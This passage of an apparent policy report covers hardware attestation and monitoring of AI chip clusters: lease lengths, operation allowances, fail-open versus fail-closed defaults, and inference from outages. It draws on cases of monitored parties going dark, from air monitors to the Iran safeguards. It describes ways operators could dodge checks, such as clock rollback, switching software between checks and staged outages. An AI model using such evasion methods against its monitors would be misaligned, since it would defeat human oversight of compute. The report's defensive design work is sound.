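A regulator can avoid some of these problems by limiting how many operations a chip can perform on one result. In the example, a day's allowance would be about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per chip. The operator would gain nothing by turning back a clock, and a faster chip would not increase the regulator's exposure. Proposals for offline licences already take this approach, letting a chip do a set amount of work before it needs new permission.

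*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a RAND analysis that found the H100 already has counters that track operations, and that designers could add logic to enforce a licensed maximum. For such a limit to work, the operator must not be able to reset or bypass the counters, and the regulator would have to decide whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

A simpler unit is the clock cycle, the tick that drives the chip's circuits. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to the time a chip is in use. A chip probably has several clocks, so it could also compare them to detect tampering. His example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under six days on a chip running at two billion cycles a second. An operator could make the licence last longer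 by slowing the chip down, but would get no extra cycles. Cycles don't solve the problem of faster chips, though, because a new chip may do more operations per cycle.

An allowance measured in operations makes outages harder for an honest operator to predict. A B300 working at the rate Tao and colleagues measured would use up a day's allowance in about 11 hours, while a mostly idle chip might last for weeks.

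An operator could also save unused allowances and use them during an outage. Petrie suggests that regulators issue more licences only after receiving proof that the chip has used its earlier ones. The regulator could also have the lease end after a set number of operations or at a set time, whichever comes first. The limit on operations would then limit the damage if the operator tampered with the clock.

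### Staggering expiry

If every machine renews on the hour, every lease in the cluster ends at the same moment. A long outage would then stop 100,000 machines at once, and all of them would request new results when the verifier came back. Gray and Cheriton warned of an "implosion of responses" when a server contacts many clients and they all reply. For widely shared files, they avoided this by having the server periodically extend all the leases with a single broadcast. That doesn't work for attestation, because the verifier has to examine each machine's evidence separately.

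Spreading renewals evenly over the hour helps, because in a long outage about 1,700 machines would then stop each minute, between 23 and 24 hours after the outage began. The verifier could spread the stoppage further by varying the leases from 18 to 24 hours. No lease should exceed 24 hours, because a longer one would let an operator do more computation without contacting the verifier. The verifier should also assign the lengths itself, because an operator that could choose would give the longest leases to the machines it meant to misuse.

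Staggering lease expiries works well for machines that do separate jobs, such as answering users' questions, because the service can shrink gradually. A large training run usually has to stop as soon as one of its machines drops out. If the leases of 10,000 machines in one run ended at different times, the first expiry would halt the run and leave the other machines idle. It makes more sense to give every machine in a run the same expiry time and vary it between runs. The operator knows the expiry time in advance, so it can save the run's progress shortly before the leases end.

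## Who gains from an outage, and do monitored parties cause them?

The default, fail-open or fail-closed, determines whether the machines keep running during an outage, and therefore who would want to cause one. Limits on leases and dark time reduce what anyone can gain by doing so.

| Default | Who gains from an outage | What they gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-open | An operator with something to hide | It can run altered software or add unapproved machines until the check works again |
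| Fail-closed | A competitor of the operator | The operator's machines stop, and its customers may leave |
| Fail-closed | An extortionist | The operator may pay to get its machines back |
| Fail-closed | A hostile state | Another country's AI work stops |
| Fail-closed | The body that runs the verifier | It can stop the machines, or threaten to, by not answering |
| Fail-static | An operator with something to hide | It can run altered software on machines it has already admitted, until their leases expire |
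| Fail-static | The operator's enemies, or the body that runs the verifier | They can keep new and restarted machines out at once, and stop the rest when the leases expire |

A dishonest operator and its enemy want opposite things from an outage. If the attestation check fails open, the enemy gains nothing by interrupting it, because the machines keep working. If the check fails closed, the dishonest operator loses its machines, as long as someone else controls something the machines need.

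Rivals seem to attack each other's online services. When Cloudflare asked customers about attacks that flood a service with traffic, 63% of those who could identify the attacker blamed a competitor and 21% blamed state-linked actors, according to Digital Watch's *China now the top DDoS target, says Cloudflare*. Another 5% admitted they had caused the disruption themselves through a misconfiguration. These are the victims' own judgements, collected by a company that sells protection against such attacks. The most frequent targets were telecommunications, internet services and gaming. The figures show that the motive is common, but not how often anyone would attack an attestation verifier.

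The verifier's operator has leverage even if it never causes an outage, which makes that leverage easy to overlook. Suppose a government runs the only verifier for a chip, and a company in another country depends on it under a fail-closed rule. The government can stop the company's cluster by not responding to verification requests, then blame a technical fault. The company has to take this into account whenever the two countries have a dispute. It might reasonably refuse a fail-closed rule unless it can help run the verifier or use a second one. Under fail-open, the machines keep running when the verifier doesn't respond, so the government doesn't have this leverage.

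Attestation of AI clusters is too new to provide much evidence on whether monitored parties act on their motives to cause outages, but other fields have monitored reluctant parties for decades.

### Air monitors that stop on dirty days

In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on air pollution, and state and local governments run the monitors that show whether an area meets them. An area that doesn't meet them faces expensive requirements to cut emissions. The EPA ignores missing days when it judges compliance, so an agency that skips monitoring on a dirty day can improve its average. Many of the same agencies also forecast pollution, so they know which days are likely to be dirty.

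A coincidence in New Jersey prompted economists to look for such behaviour. In September 2013, officials closed two of the three toll lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge for five days as political retribution, causing huge traffic jams. A nearby monitor on the roof of the Jersey City Firehouse recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, its longest gap in the decade since it was installed. The EPA investigated and attributed the gap to an equipment malfunction. The gap began three days before the lanes closed, which is equally consistent with a malfunction and with advance knowledge of the closure.

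In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) asked whether the same monitor tended to miss data when the local government expected pollution, without trying to settle that case. They used the government's public air-quality alerts, 21 separate episodes between 2007 and 2014, as evidence of what it expected. The monitor normally produced data on 88% of scheduled days. That rate was 10 percentage points lower in the week around an alert and about 28 points lower on the day of the alert. To check whether this could be luck, they moved the alerts to random dates 5,000 times, and only 1.4% of the random sets gave a difference that large.

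They then ran the test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. It flagged 11.7% of them, or about 159, whereas chance alone would flag about 68 at the usual 5% threshold. Most of the excess came from monitors that recorded less around alerts. Fourteen metropolitan areas had 60% of the flagged monitors, including 23 of the 86 tested around Phoenix, while Chicago and Philadelphia had many monitors but very few flagged ones. Monitors in counties that had failed a federal standard were 6.6 percentage points more likely to be flagged.

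As a further check, Mu and colleagues used readings from neighbouring monitors to estimate fine-particle pollution on days when a flagged monitor recorded no data. Very dirty days were more common among these days than among days with data. At unflagged monitors, the two sets of days looked the same.

The study does not show that air agencies generally cheat, since the average monitor ran just as steadily around alerts as at other times. Chance probably accounts for a good part of the list, though the test alone cannot show which part. EPA officials who were shown the findings suggested that agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for high pollution. That is possible, but a monitor serviced for a high-pollution day should be running when the day arrives, and in Jersey City the rate was lowest on the alert day and the day before it. Mu and colleagues published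 the peer-reviewed study in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2026.

A monitored party that knows the schedule can misbehave between checks without switching off the monitor. Some American air pollution monitors run only one day in six, on dates announced in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data and found that the air in monitored areas was significantly worse on the other five days. An operator who switches software between hourly checks is doing the same thing.

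A monitored party can also influence whoever runs the monitor. China's central government transferred pollution monitoring stations from local governments to outside firms. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that local governments then bought significantly more from the firms assigned to monitor them. The paper's slides report that after such purchases, the stations' readings of fine particles fell by 6% while satellite measurements did not change. A captured monitor keeps reporting, so a regulator that looks only for outages will miss it.

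Companies may also be selective about disclosing their carbon emissions. In *Corporate Omissions*, Crippa, Berg and Rigobon (2026) estimated that among listed US firms between 2012 and 2023, higher emitters were less likely to disclose. This evidence is weaker than the air-monitor study because the emissions of firms that don't disclose must be estimated with a statistical model, whereas in the air study there was often another monitor a few miles away.

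### Fishing vessels that go dark

Many ships carry an automatic identification system (AIS), a transmitter that broadcasts their position to prevent collisions. Satellites pick up the signals, so researchers can also use them to follow fishing fleets, but a captain can turn the transmitter off.

A missing signal may have an innocent cause, such as interference in crowded waters or a lack of satellites overhead. Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, therefore excluded gaps they could not interpret, keeping only those that lasted at least 12 hours, began more than 50 nautical miles from shore, and occurred where satellites normally received more than ten signals a day from a vessel. The vessel also had to have transmitted often in the 12 hours before the gap. They tested this rule on gaps that a satellite company had already labelled. It wrongly flagged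 3.72% of the innocent gaps, and 86% of the gaps it flagged were deliberate.

For 2017 to 2019, the rule flagged 55,368 suspected cases of disabling, which hid up to 6% of the fleet's activity in those waters, or more than 4.9 million hours. Over 40% of the vessels there had at least one suspected case. If the error rate from the test holds here, nearly 8,000 of the cases were false positives.

The places where vessels turned off their transmitters suggest that many were hiding something. Disabling was most common near refrigerated cargo ships, which can take on a catch at sea and so help a vessel avoid inspection in port, and near the edges of national fishing zones. Around zones claimed by two countries, it was twice as common as the amount of fishing would predict. The vessel Oyang 77 turned off its transmitter nine times beside Argentina's zone before the Argentine coast guard caught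 it and charged it with fishing illegally inside the zone.

But Welch and colleagues could not confirm which of the cases were illegal, because the rules on AIS vary by country, region and size of vessel. Vessels also have lawful reasons to turn off AIS. Those that catch tuna with large encircling nets often did so near West Africa and in the Arabian Sea, where pirates are active. Off Alaska, American trawlers were probably hiding good fishing grounds from competitors. The US government could still follow them through a separate tracking system, which they can't legally disable and whose signals competitors can't receive.

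In one case, a vessel turned off its main transmitter but left on a second one attached to its fishing gear. The second signal showed it meeting a refrigerated cargo ship and transferring its catch, which both ships had permission to do. A regulator of AI clusters should expect similar cases, where an operator goes silent to protect a trade secret rather than to break a rule. This is a good reason to design attestation to reveal as little as possible about an operator's business.

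### The stations that fell silent after Nyonoksa

The best-known case involves Russia, where an explosion during a missile test near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea coast, released radioactive material on 8 August 2019. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear tests. About 80 of its stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and seven of those were operating in Russia.

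Finnegan (2019) reported for ABC News, in *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast*, that two of the Russian stations stopped sending data on 10 August and two more on 13 August. Other accounts imply that five stopped. Webb (2019) wrote in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* that only two of the seven were transmitting by 13 August.

The order of the failures attracted attention. The first two stations to fail, Dubna and Kirov, were the closest to the explosion. They went offline just before any particles were likely to reach them, according to a simulation described in The Moscow Times' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019). The cloud then turned towards Siberia, where the later failures occurred. Two stations in the far east, away from its path, kept working throughout, according to Meduza's *Russian officials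 have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019). Meduza also reported that Russia's Defence Ministry conducted the missile test and controlled the stations.

Russia gave two explanations. It told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". On 20 August, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that sending the data was voluntary and that the accident was none of the CTBTO's business. A CTBTO spokesperson conceded to Finnegan that sharing was "not binding", partly because the treaty cannot take full effect until several more countries ratify it. The two explanations are compatible, but Russia had no need to argue that it was free to stop sending data if the network had failed.

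Russia had already acknowledged the explosion, so the motive was probably to protect the weapon's design. The mix of radioactive isotopes in the air can reveal what kind of device produced them. If that was the motive, the silence achieved little, because Russia's own weather service later published a list of isotopes that confirmed a nuclear reaction. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control researcher, told Reuters in a report carried by The Fiji Times that the sensor network was too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data.

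Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a scientist at the Middlebury Institute in California, calculated that it was "extraordinarily unlikely" that five stations would independently go quiet within days of each other (Pollack, 2019, *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*). But Russia had blamed its network, and a single network fault could silence several stations at once. It's harder to see why such a fault would spread in two steps and spare the stations away from the cloud. Michael Schöppner, a risk scientist in Vienna, told DW that the pattern could indicate that someone had switched the stations off deliberately.

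By 20 August, two stations were transmitting again and sending data from the days they had missed. CTBTO head Lassina Zerbo praised the "excellent cooperation" of their Russian operators. The case against Russia is strong but circumstantial, as it would have been for a regulator that had to act on it.

### Signs of an induced outage

A regulator investigating an outage can start by finding out how far it extends. If every cluster that uses the verifier loses contact, the cause is probably a breakdown of the verifier or an attack on it. If only one site loses contact, the cause is probably at or near that site. Neither inference is certain. In the 2018 measurements of web certificate servers, some servers failed every request from one part of the world while answering requests from elsewhere. Faulty collateral for one type of chip could likewise look like a local problem if only one cluster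 uses that chip. It also helps to check the site's other connections, because a cluster that still serves its customers while its attestation traffic disappears has not lost its Internet connection.

The timing of an outage is persuasive evidence but easy to misuse, because an investigator who looks hard enough will find something suspicious that happened the same week. Mu and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing the gaps with the local government's own alerts and measuring how often random dates would match the gaps equally well. For an AI cluster, the regulator could decide in advance to compare outages with deliveries of new chips, scheduled inspections and large rises in power use.

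Surprise checks are an even better test, because the regulator picks their times at random, so an honest site's faults coincide with them only by chance. Suppose a site is normally out of contact 1% of the time, and the regulator makes 20 surprise checks a year, far enough apart that no single outage covers two. The chance that an honest site misses three or more in a year is about one in a thousand.

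If only the connection failed, a station can keep measuring and send the data later, as two of the Russian stations began to do. Attested chips could similarly keep a signed log of their measurements during an outage and deliver it when contact returns. A complete log would be good evidence of an innocent fault, if the operator could not alter it or make the chip skip an entry. A missing log would suggest that more than the connection had stopped.

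These signs can show that somebody probably caused an outage, but they are less useful for identifying who did. The table of gains helps with that. If a single site stops reporting under a fail-closed rule and its machines stop, the operator loses the most, so an enemy becomes a more plausible suspect. If the machines keep running, an enemy has gained almost nothing, so suspicion shifts to the operator.

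### How much one outage should change a regulator's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, can turn these signs into numbers. Suppose a regulator believes that 2% of sites are cheating. In any month, an honest site has a 1% chance of an outage that affects it alone, and a cheating site has a 50% chance. These numbers are invented. If a site goes dark, the probability that it is cheating is

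(0.02 × 0.50) ÷ (0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.505

or about 50%. Counting sites makes the reason clearer. Out of 10,000 sites, 200 are cheating, and 100 of those go dark in a month. Of the 9,800 honest sites, 98 go dark. The regulator sees 198 silent sites, and about half of them are cheating.

The result depends heavily on how often honest sites lose contact:

| Monthly chance that an honest site goes dark | Honest sites dark, out of 9,800 | Cheating sites dark, out of 200 | Probability that a dark site is cheating |
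|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 980 | 100 | 9% |
| 5% | 490 | 100 | 17% |
| 1% | 98 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.1% | About 10 | 100 | 91% |

When an attestation system is unreliable, a regulator can learn little from silence because nearly all the silent sites are honest, but when the system is very reliable, silence is strong evidence of cheating. Spending money on a second network route or a spare verifier therefore makes a cheat's best excuse, a technical fault, less believable, as well as keeping honest machines running. A cheating site that wants to pass for an honest one can go dark only about as often as honest sites do, and if that is once in 1,000 months, it can hardly use outages at all.

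The regulator can measure the rate of innocent outages. The CTBTO has done similar work on its own network. *Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA) of the IMS radionuclide station network* sorts by type the failures of 63 particle samplers and 19 gas samplers in 2013 and 2014. For AI clusters, a trial period at sites with no reason to cheat would give a baseline. Welch and colleagues' filters suggest that the regulator could also reduce the rate by excluding outages where the connection is known to be poor. But an operator could exploit that exception by keeping its connection poor.

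A second outage should raise suspicion further, but how much depends on why honest sites fail. If outages are independent from month to month, there is a 98% chance that a site with outages two months in a row is cheating. But a site with a faulty router is likely to have more outages until somebody replaces it. If an honest site that has just had an outage has a 30% chance of another the next month, the second outage raises the probability of cheating only from 50% to 63%. The regulator could require the operator to repair the fault and show the repair to an inspector, which would make another outage much harder to explain.

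The starting estimate of how common cheating is also matters. If 0.2% of sites are cheating, one outage in the original example raises the probability that a site is cheating to 9%. If 10% are cheating, the probability rises to 85%. Neither probability would justify a severe penalty without further evidence, but even 9% could justify an inspection, which burdens an honest operator much less than a shutdown.

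An operator's enemies can also take an honest site offline, which makes an outage weaker evidence of cheating. If attackers took another 5% of honest sites offline each month, on top of the 1% that failed by accident, the probability that an offline site was cheating would fall from 50% to about 15%. Cheating sites could then plausibly claim to be victims. And if the regulator punished every site that went offline, an attacker could get a rival punished by taking its site offline.

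## How do regulators in other fields treat missing monitoring data?

Regulators in other fields often decide in advance what happens when monitoring data are missing, so they can act without establishing the cause of every gap. Many choose a response between ignoring the gap and shutting everything down. A US power plant whose emissions monitor fails can keep running but must report pessimistic estimates of its emissions. A fishing vessel whose tracker fails can stay at sea if its captain reports its position by hand. A Ukrainian cash register can work offline for a few days before it locks.

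### Power plants pay for missing hours

Most US power plants that burn fossil fuels must continuously measure the gases leaving their chimneys and report hourly figures to the EPA. The agency uses the figures to enforce cap-and-trade programmes, in which a plant must hand over one allowance for each ton it emits. If the monitor fails, the plant must fill in a figure for each missing hour using a set formula.

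The formula for sulphur dioxide depends on the length of the gap and on the monitor's availability. *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), defines availability as the percentage of the plant's last 8,760 operating hours (a year of non-stop running) that have valid data. The plant recalculates this percentage for every hour of a gap, and hours covered by a certified backup monitor count as valid.

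eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* sets four tiers of availability:

| Monitor availability | Length of gap | Sulphur dioxide value for each missing hour |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hour before the gap and the hour after it |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if that is higher |
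| 90% to just under 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hour before the gap and the hour after it |
| 90% to just under 95% | Over 8 hours | 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if that is higher |
| 80% to just under 90% | Any | Highest reading in the last 720 valid hours |
| Below 80% | Any | Maximum potential concentration |

The 90th percentile is the level that only a tenth of the readings exceed. The maximum potential concentration is a worst case for the plant, which a gas plant, for example, can calculate from the sulphur and energy content of its fuel. If a monitor has no valid history, the eCFR text requires the maximum potential value from the first missing hour.

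The same four tiers apply to nitrogen oxides and the flow of gas up the chimney, but the plant looks back over 2,160 valid hours and generally uses readings taken when it was running at a similar load. For oxygen, the plant has to substitute a low value instead of a high one, since less oxygen in the chimney implies that the plant burned more fuel.

Suppose a plant runs continuously and its monitor, which has had 100% availability, fails for 80 days. The plant actually emits one ton of sulphur dioxide an hour, at a concentration of 200 parts per million (ppm). In the monitor's last 720 valid hours, the 90th percentile was 250 ppm, the 95th was 300 ppm and the highest reading was 400 ppm. The plant's maximum potential concentration is 2,000 ppm. These numbers are invented. The flow of gas stays constant, so the reported tons rise in proportion to the reported concentration.

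| Missing hours | Availability at the end | Value used | Tons emitted | Tons reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 438 | 95% | 250 ppm | 438 | 548 |
| 439 to 876 | 90% | 300 ppm | 438 | 657 |
| 877 to 1,752 | 80% | 400 ppm | 876 | 1,752 |
| 1,753 to 1,920 | 78% | 2,000 ppm | 168 | 1,680 |

The plant emits 1,920 tons but has to report about 4,640. The last week adds nearly as many reported tons as the five weeks before it, so the owner has a strong reason to repair the monitor before day 73, when availability drops below 80%.

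If the plant has equipment that removes sulphur and can show that the equipment worked properly throughout the gap, it can use a lower number in the last two tiers. In the final week of the example, it could report 500 ppm, which is 1.25 times its highest recent reading with the equipment running, as long as the maximum it would expect under those conditions is no higher. That would cut the week's reported emissions from 1,680 tons to 420.

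EPA (2021) explains that plants try to minimise missing data because they don't want to overreport emissions. Between 2015 and 2019, only 0.6% of operating hours across 3,963 generating units had missing or invalid data, ranging from 0.2% for oxygen to 1.1% for gas flow. In practice, about 42% of the missing hours were filled with values from the group most likely to overestimate emissions.

The low rate is consistent with the incentive working, but plants might have kept their monitors running anyway, and there is no comparison group of plants without the rule. Still, the EPA ignores missing days from local air monitors, which creates the opposite incentive, and some governments appear to have taken advantage of it.

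The mildest tier leaves some room for abuse. A plant could burn dirtier coal for 12 hours with its monitor off and report the average of the cleaner hours on either side. If its availability began at 100%, it could repeat this until it had missed 438 hours in a year. The rule is lenient with short gaps because most are innocent, and substituting a harsh value during every routine repair would overstate honest plants' emissions.

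The substitution rule makes monitor downtime expensive without cutting off anyone's electricity. An enemy who disabled the monitor would cost the plant some allowances but could not shut it down. How expensive the downtime is depends on the price of an allowance. The plant in the example needs about 2,700 extra allowances, which would cost about $1.4 million at $500 each. At $1 each, the owner might not hurry to repair the monitor.

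The approach works only if the missing quantity has a known upper limit, because otherwise nobody could choose the value for the worst tier. The harm must also be one that money can offset. An extra ton of sulphur dioxide does roughly the same damage whether or not the plant recorded it, and surrendering an allowance for it leaves one fewer for others to use. A missing quantity of bomb-grade uranium also has an upper limit, but no regulator would accept payment for it. Finally, the regulator has to know whether the plant was running, because the formula fills in only operating hours.

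### Fishing vessels report by hand

Many fishing vessels must carry a vessel monitoring system (VMS), a satellite unit that sends their position to the authorities. If the unit breaks, ordering the vessel to stop fishing immediately could waste a voyage of several weeks, but letting it continue unobserved would reward anyone who broke the unit on purpose.

NOAA Fisheries' *Manual Position Reporting Requirements for U.S. Vessel Operators in the Pacific Islands* describes a U.S. compromise for certain vessels in that region. A captain whose tracking unit malfunctions must send position reports manually. Purse seiners, which catch tuna with large encircling nets, must report every four hours, and other vessels every six. If the captain misses reports or sends inaccurate ones, the authorities may order the vessel back to port and keep it there until the unit works.

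The European Union's Implementing Regulation 404/2011 likewise required a report every four hours, and it normally barred a vessel in port from leaving until its tracking device worked. The captain could therefore finish the current voyage but not begin another, which limited how long the exception lasted and gave the owner a reason to pay for a repair.

Manual reports are weaker evidence than automatic ones because the captain may have a reason to falsify them. Even accurate reports leave gaps. If they are four hours apart, a vessel travelling at 12 knots could go 24 nautical miles into a closed area and return between them. The authorities can compare the reports with catch records, patrols and satellite images, but they no longer have the unit's independent record of the vessel's track.

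The reports do keep the captain in contact and on record. If a captain reports a false position, a patrol aircraft can disprove it, whereas a captain who sends nothing can still blame the equipment. Sending six reports a day is also a nuisance, which makes a broken unit less attractive as an excuse.

### Cash registers lock after three days

Some governments require shops to use cash registers that report sales to the tax authority. In Ukraine, a register that can't deliver its records stores them and keeps working. According to the State Tax Service of Ukraine's *In connection with an increase in cases of power outages* (2022), a hardware register locks and can't record sales if the tax server has not received its data within 72 hours of the daily closing report. Another notice from the State Tax Service explains that the register unlocks and sends the stored records automatically once the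 connection returns.

A shopkeeper gains little by unplugging the cable, because the register keeps recording sales and will send them later. The lock limits how late the records can be. Part 75 has to be harsher because a broken emissions monitor measures nothing, so the true figures are lost.

Software registers, which run on devices such as phones or computers, have different limits. A business can use one offline for up to 36 hours at a time and 168 hours in a calendar month. While offline, the program takes its receipt numbers from a range that the tax server issued earlier, and it has to send copies of the receipts within an hour of reconnecting. The monthly limit works like a cap on dark time, but it resets on the first of each month, so a business could use up its hours late in one month and start on the next month's allowance soon after. A rolling window would prevent this.

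Russia's invasion of Ukraine made long outages common. A law of March 2022 allowed businesses to exceed the offline limits for software registers during martial law. Ukraine also suspended most penalties for breaking cash-register rules, except those for goods subject to excise duty. In a November 2022 notice, the tax service still described the 72-hour lock on hardware registers as working. Parliament can lift a legal limit for every business in a day, but a limit built into a register remains until someone modifies the register or restores its connection.

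The law gave hardware users, but not software users, another way to trade through a power cut. Hardware users could record sales in paper books or on a registered reserve machine for up to seven working days.

The suspension left a limit on receipts in place. A program can hold at most 2,000 receipt numbers issued in advance, according to *PRRO failed to register due to a glitch*, a guide from Vchasno, a company that sells register software. A shop that makes 500 sales a day would run out after four days, while a quiet one could last for weeks. The limit is similar to giving a chip a fixed allowance of operations.

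On 12 December 2023, a cyberattack disabled Kyivstar, one of Ukraine's largest mobile networks, and many registers lost their connection. The same day, the State Tax Service of Ukraine announced in *Users of software registrars of settlement operations, attention!* (2023) that its own server was working normally and told affected users to go offline or change network. The announcement was useful because it told shops where the fault was and that they could continue to trade legally. dev.ua's *Cloudflare caused a failure in the work of Ukrainian fiscalization services* describes a separate incident, when a worldwide Cloudflare outage interrupted some of the services behind software registers.

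Russia had a mass failure of the cash registers themselves on 20 December 2017, during the busy shopping days before New Year. The government had required retailers to use internet-connected registers since July. *Russia Suffers Holiday Retail Nightmare as Cash Registers Crash* (Khrennikov and Mazneva, 2017) reported that some machines made by Shtrikh-M stopped working properly. Some shops belonging to Magnit, the country's second-largest retailer, temporarily stopped work, as did fuel stations owned by Rosneft and Gazprom Neft.

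A manufacturer blamed the failure on an incorrect calendar date, according to Meduza's *Russian retailers lose 2.5 billion rubles thanks to cash register mass outage* (2017). A timed lock did not cause the failure, which affected about 9% of the retail market. The size of the loss is uncertain. Meduza gives 2.5 billion roubles ($42.6 million), while Khrennikov and Mazneva give up to 10 billion, and both attribute their numbers to the same lobby group for online retailers.

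During the outage, the Russian tax service let businesses sell without registers. It switched to failing open because enforcing the requirement would have closed shops that had done nothing wrong. Such a waiver is hard to avoid when thousands of businesses lose their equipment at once, and everyone can predict it. This gives someone who wants a day of unrecorded sales a reason to break the whole system rather than one register. An authority can reduce that incentive by deciding in advance who may grant a waiver, how long it lasts, and what records businesses must keep in the meantime.

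### Nuclear inspectors lose track

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert declared nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors measure the material and may then seal its container or point a camera at the store. If the seal is intact and the recording complete when they return, they can rely on the earlier measurement without reopening everything. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?* explains that the agency loses it when an interruption lasts so long that inspectors can no longer verify the material's location, storage or condition.

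When a seal breaks or a camera fails, inspectors can usually measure the material again. This is slow and expensive, but it works if the material is still there and the country lets them in. Re-measuring works less well for past activity. If a workshop made parts while its camera was missing, inspectors can count the parts the owner shows them but can't be sure there were no others.

Iran's case shows how a monitoring record can deteriorate in stages. Under a 2015 agreement with world powers, the IAEA installed cameras at sites including workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In February 2021, Iran stopped giving the agency the recordings. It left the cameras in place and promised to hand over the data if the United States lifted sanctions. Later that year, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told its governing board that Iran's failure to allow access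 to the equipment was "seriously compromising" the agency's ability to maintain continuity of knowledge, according to a statement reproduced by Crisis Group.

In June 2022, after the board criticised Iran over uranium traces at undeclared sites, Iran removed 27 of the cameras. About 40 others stayed because a separate safeguards agreement required them. Grossi warned that the agency would not be able to restore its knowledge if the gap lasted more than three or four weeks. The agency later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges. Reinstalled cameras could not show what the workshops had made during the gap.

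Before June 2025, inspectors could still measure Iran's declared uranium. They were visiting Iranian nuclear facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Israel and the United States then bombed several of the sites, and Iran stopped inspectors from returning to them. A second war began on 28 February 2026.

By November 2026, the International Atomic Energy Agency could not verify the location or condition of Iran's 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", according to The Business Times. He did not claim that Iran had diverted any uranium. An inspector without data can refuse to give a clean report, but that refusal doesn't prove a violation.

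Iran and the agency disagree about whether an attack excuses Iran's failure to report. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* cites an Iranian letter of February 2026 that called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The agency replied in a June report that Iran could not suspend its obligations "under any circumstances" (The Korea Times, 2026). The attacks explain why inspectors can't reach material in a collapsed building. They explain less well why Iran hasn't told the agency what has happened to its stocks, although Iran may fear that the answer would help its enemies choose targets.

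That fear makes it harder to restore inspections, and a monitored party that has been bombed will reasonably want to know who else receives its data. Iran has accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. When the US State Department offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, Iran complained that the reward could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi promised to protect confidential information.

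Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that Grossi urged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would allow inspectors back. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility. The same month, the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

### A duty not to interfere

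Arms-control treaties address deliberate gaps more directly. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited US and Soviet missile defences. Each country checked the other's compliance mainly with "national technical means", such as its own satellites, so it did not need the other's permission.

Article XII protected those means. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or impede it through deliberate concealment. Neither side had to change its existing construction practices, so a shipyard or factory that already had a roof could keep it. The protection covered only monitoring that respected international law, so it applied to satellites but not to trespassing aircraft.

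The duty not to interfere made interference a breach in itself. A side whose satellite was blinded had to show who had done it and that it was deliberate, but did not have to prove that the other side was also building a forbidden radar. The treaty also created a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two sides could raise ambiguous events, including unintended interference.

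A later dispute over missile tests showed how hard it can be to define concealment. Missiles transmit technical data during test flights, and the SALT II treaty of 1979 barred either side from encrypting those data if doing so impeded verification. In the 1980s, the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking this rule. Soviet officials asked which data the Americans needed, but they were reluctant to answer because a list would have revealed what US intelligence could intercept.

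Non-interference clauses bind only the parties that sign them. The ABM Treaty did not protect satellites from attack by a third country, and a party's last resort against a violation was to withdraw. The United States withdrew in 2002 for reasons unrelated to interference. New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, contained the same non-interference clauses.

### The rules side by side

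| Regime | Grace period | Burden of proof | Penalty | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US power plants | No deadline, but milder values apply to short gaps at reliable monitors | The plant must report pessimistic values unless it can show that its pollution controls worked | Extra reported emissions, which use up allowances | A certified backup monitor can fill the gap |
| US fishing vessels in the Pacific | Continues while manual reports arrive every four or six hours | The captain must supply positions | An order to stay in port until the unit works | Manual reports replace the broken unit |
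| Ukrainian hardware registers | 72 hours | The shop must deliver its stored records | The register locks | Paper books or a reserve register during power cuts |
| Ukrainian software registers | 36 hours at a time and 168 hours a month | The shop must deliver its stored receipts | Loss of permission to trade offline, and possible fines | Martial law suspends the time limits |
| Nuclear safeguards | No general right to a gap | The state must account for its material | No clean report, then possible referral to the Security Council | The IAEA does not accept that a state can suspend its duties |
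| ABM Treaty | None for deliberate interference | The complaining side must show interference | A formal dispute and, in the end, withdrawal | The joint commission could discuss accidents |

The monitored party bears the burden of missing data in every regime except the treaty. That is easier to justify when the party controls the equipment and can install a spare than when an enemy has destroyed the equipment. In the latter case, Ukraine relaxed its limits for shops during a war, at the risk of some unpaid tax, while the IAEA has kept its demands in place because the missing uranium could be enough for several bombs.

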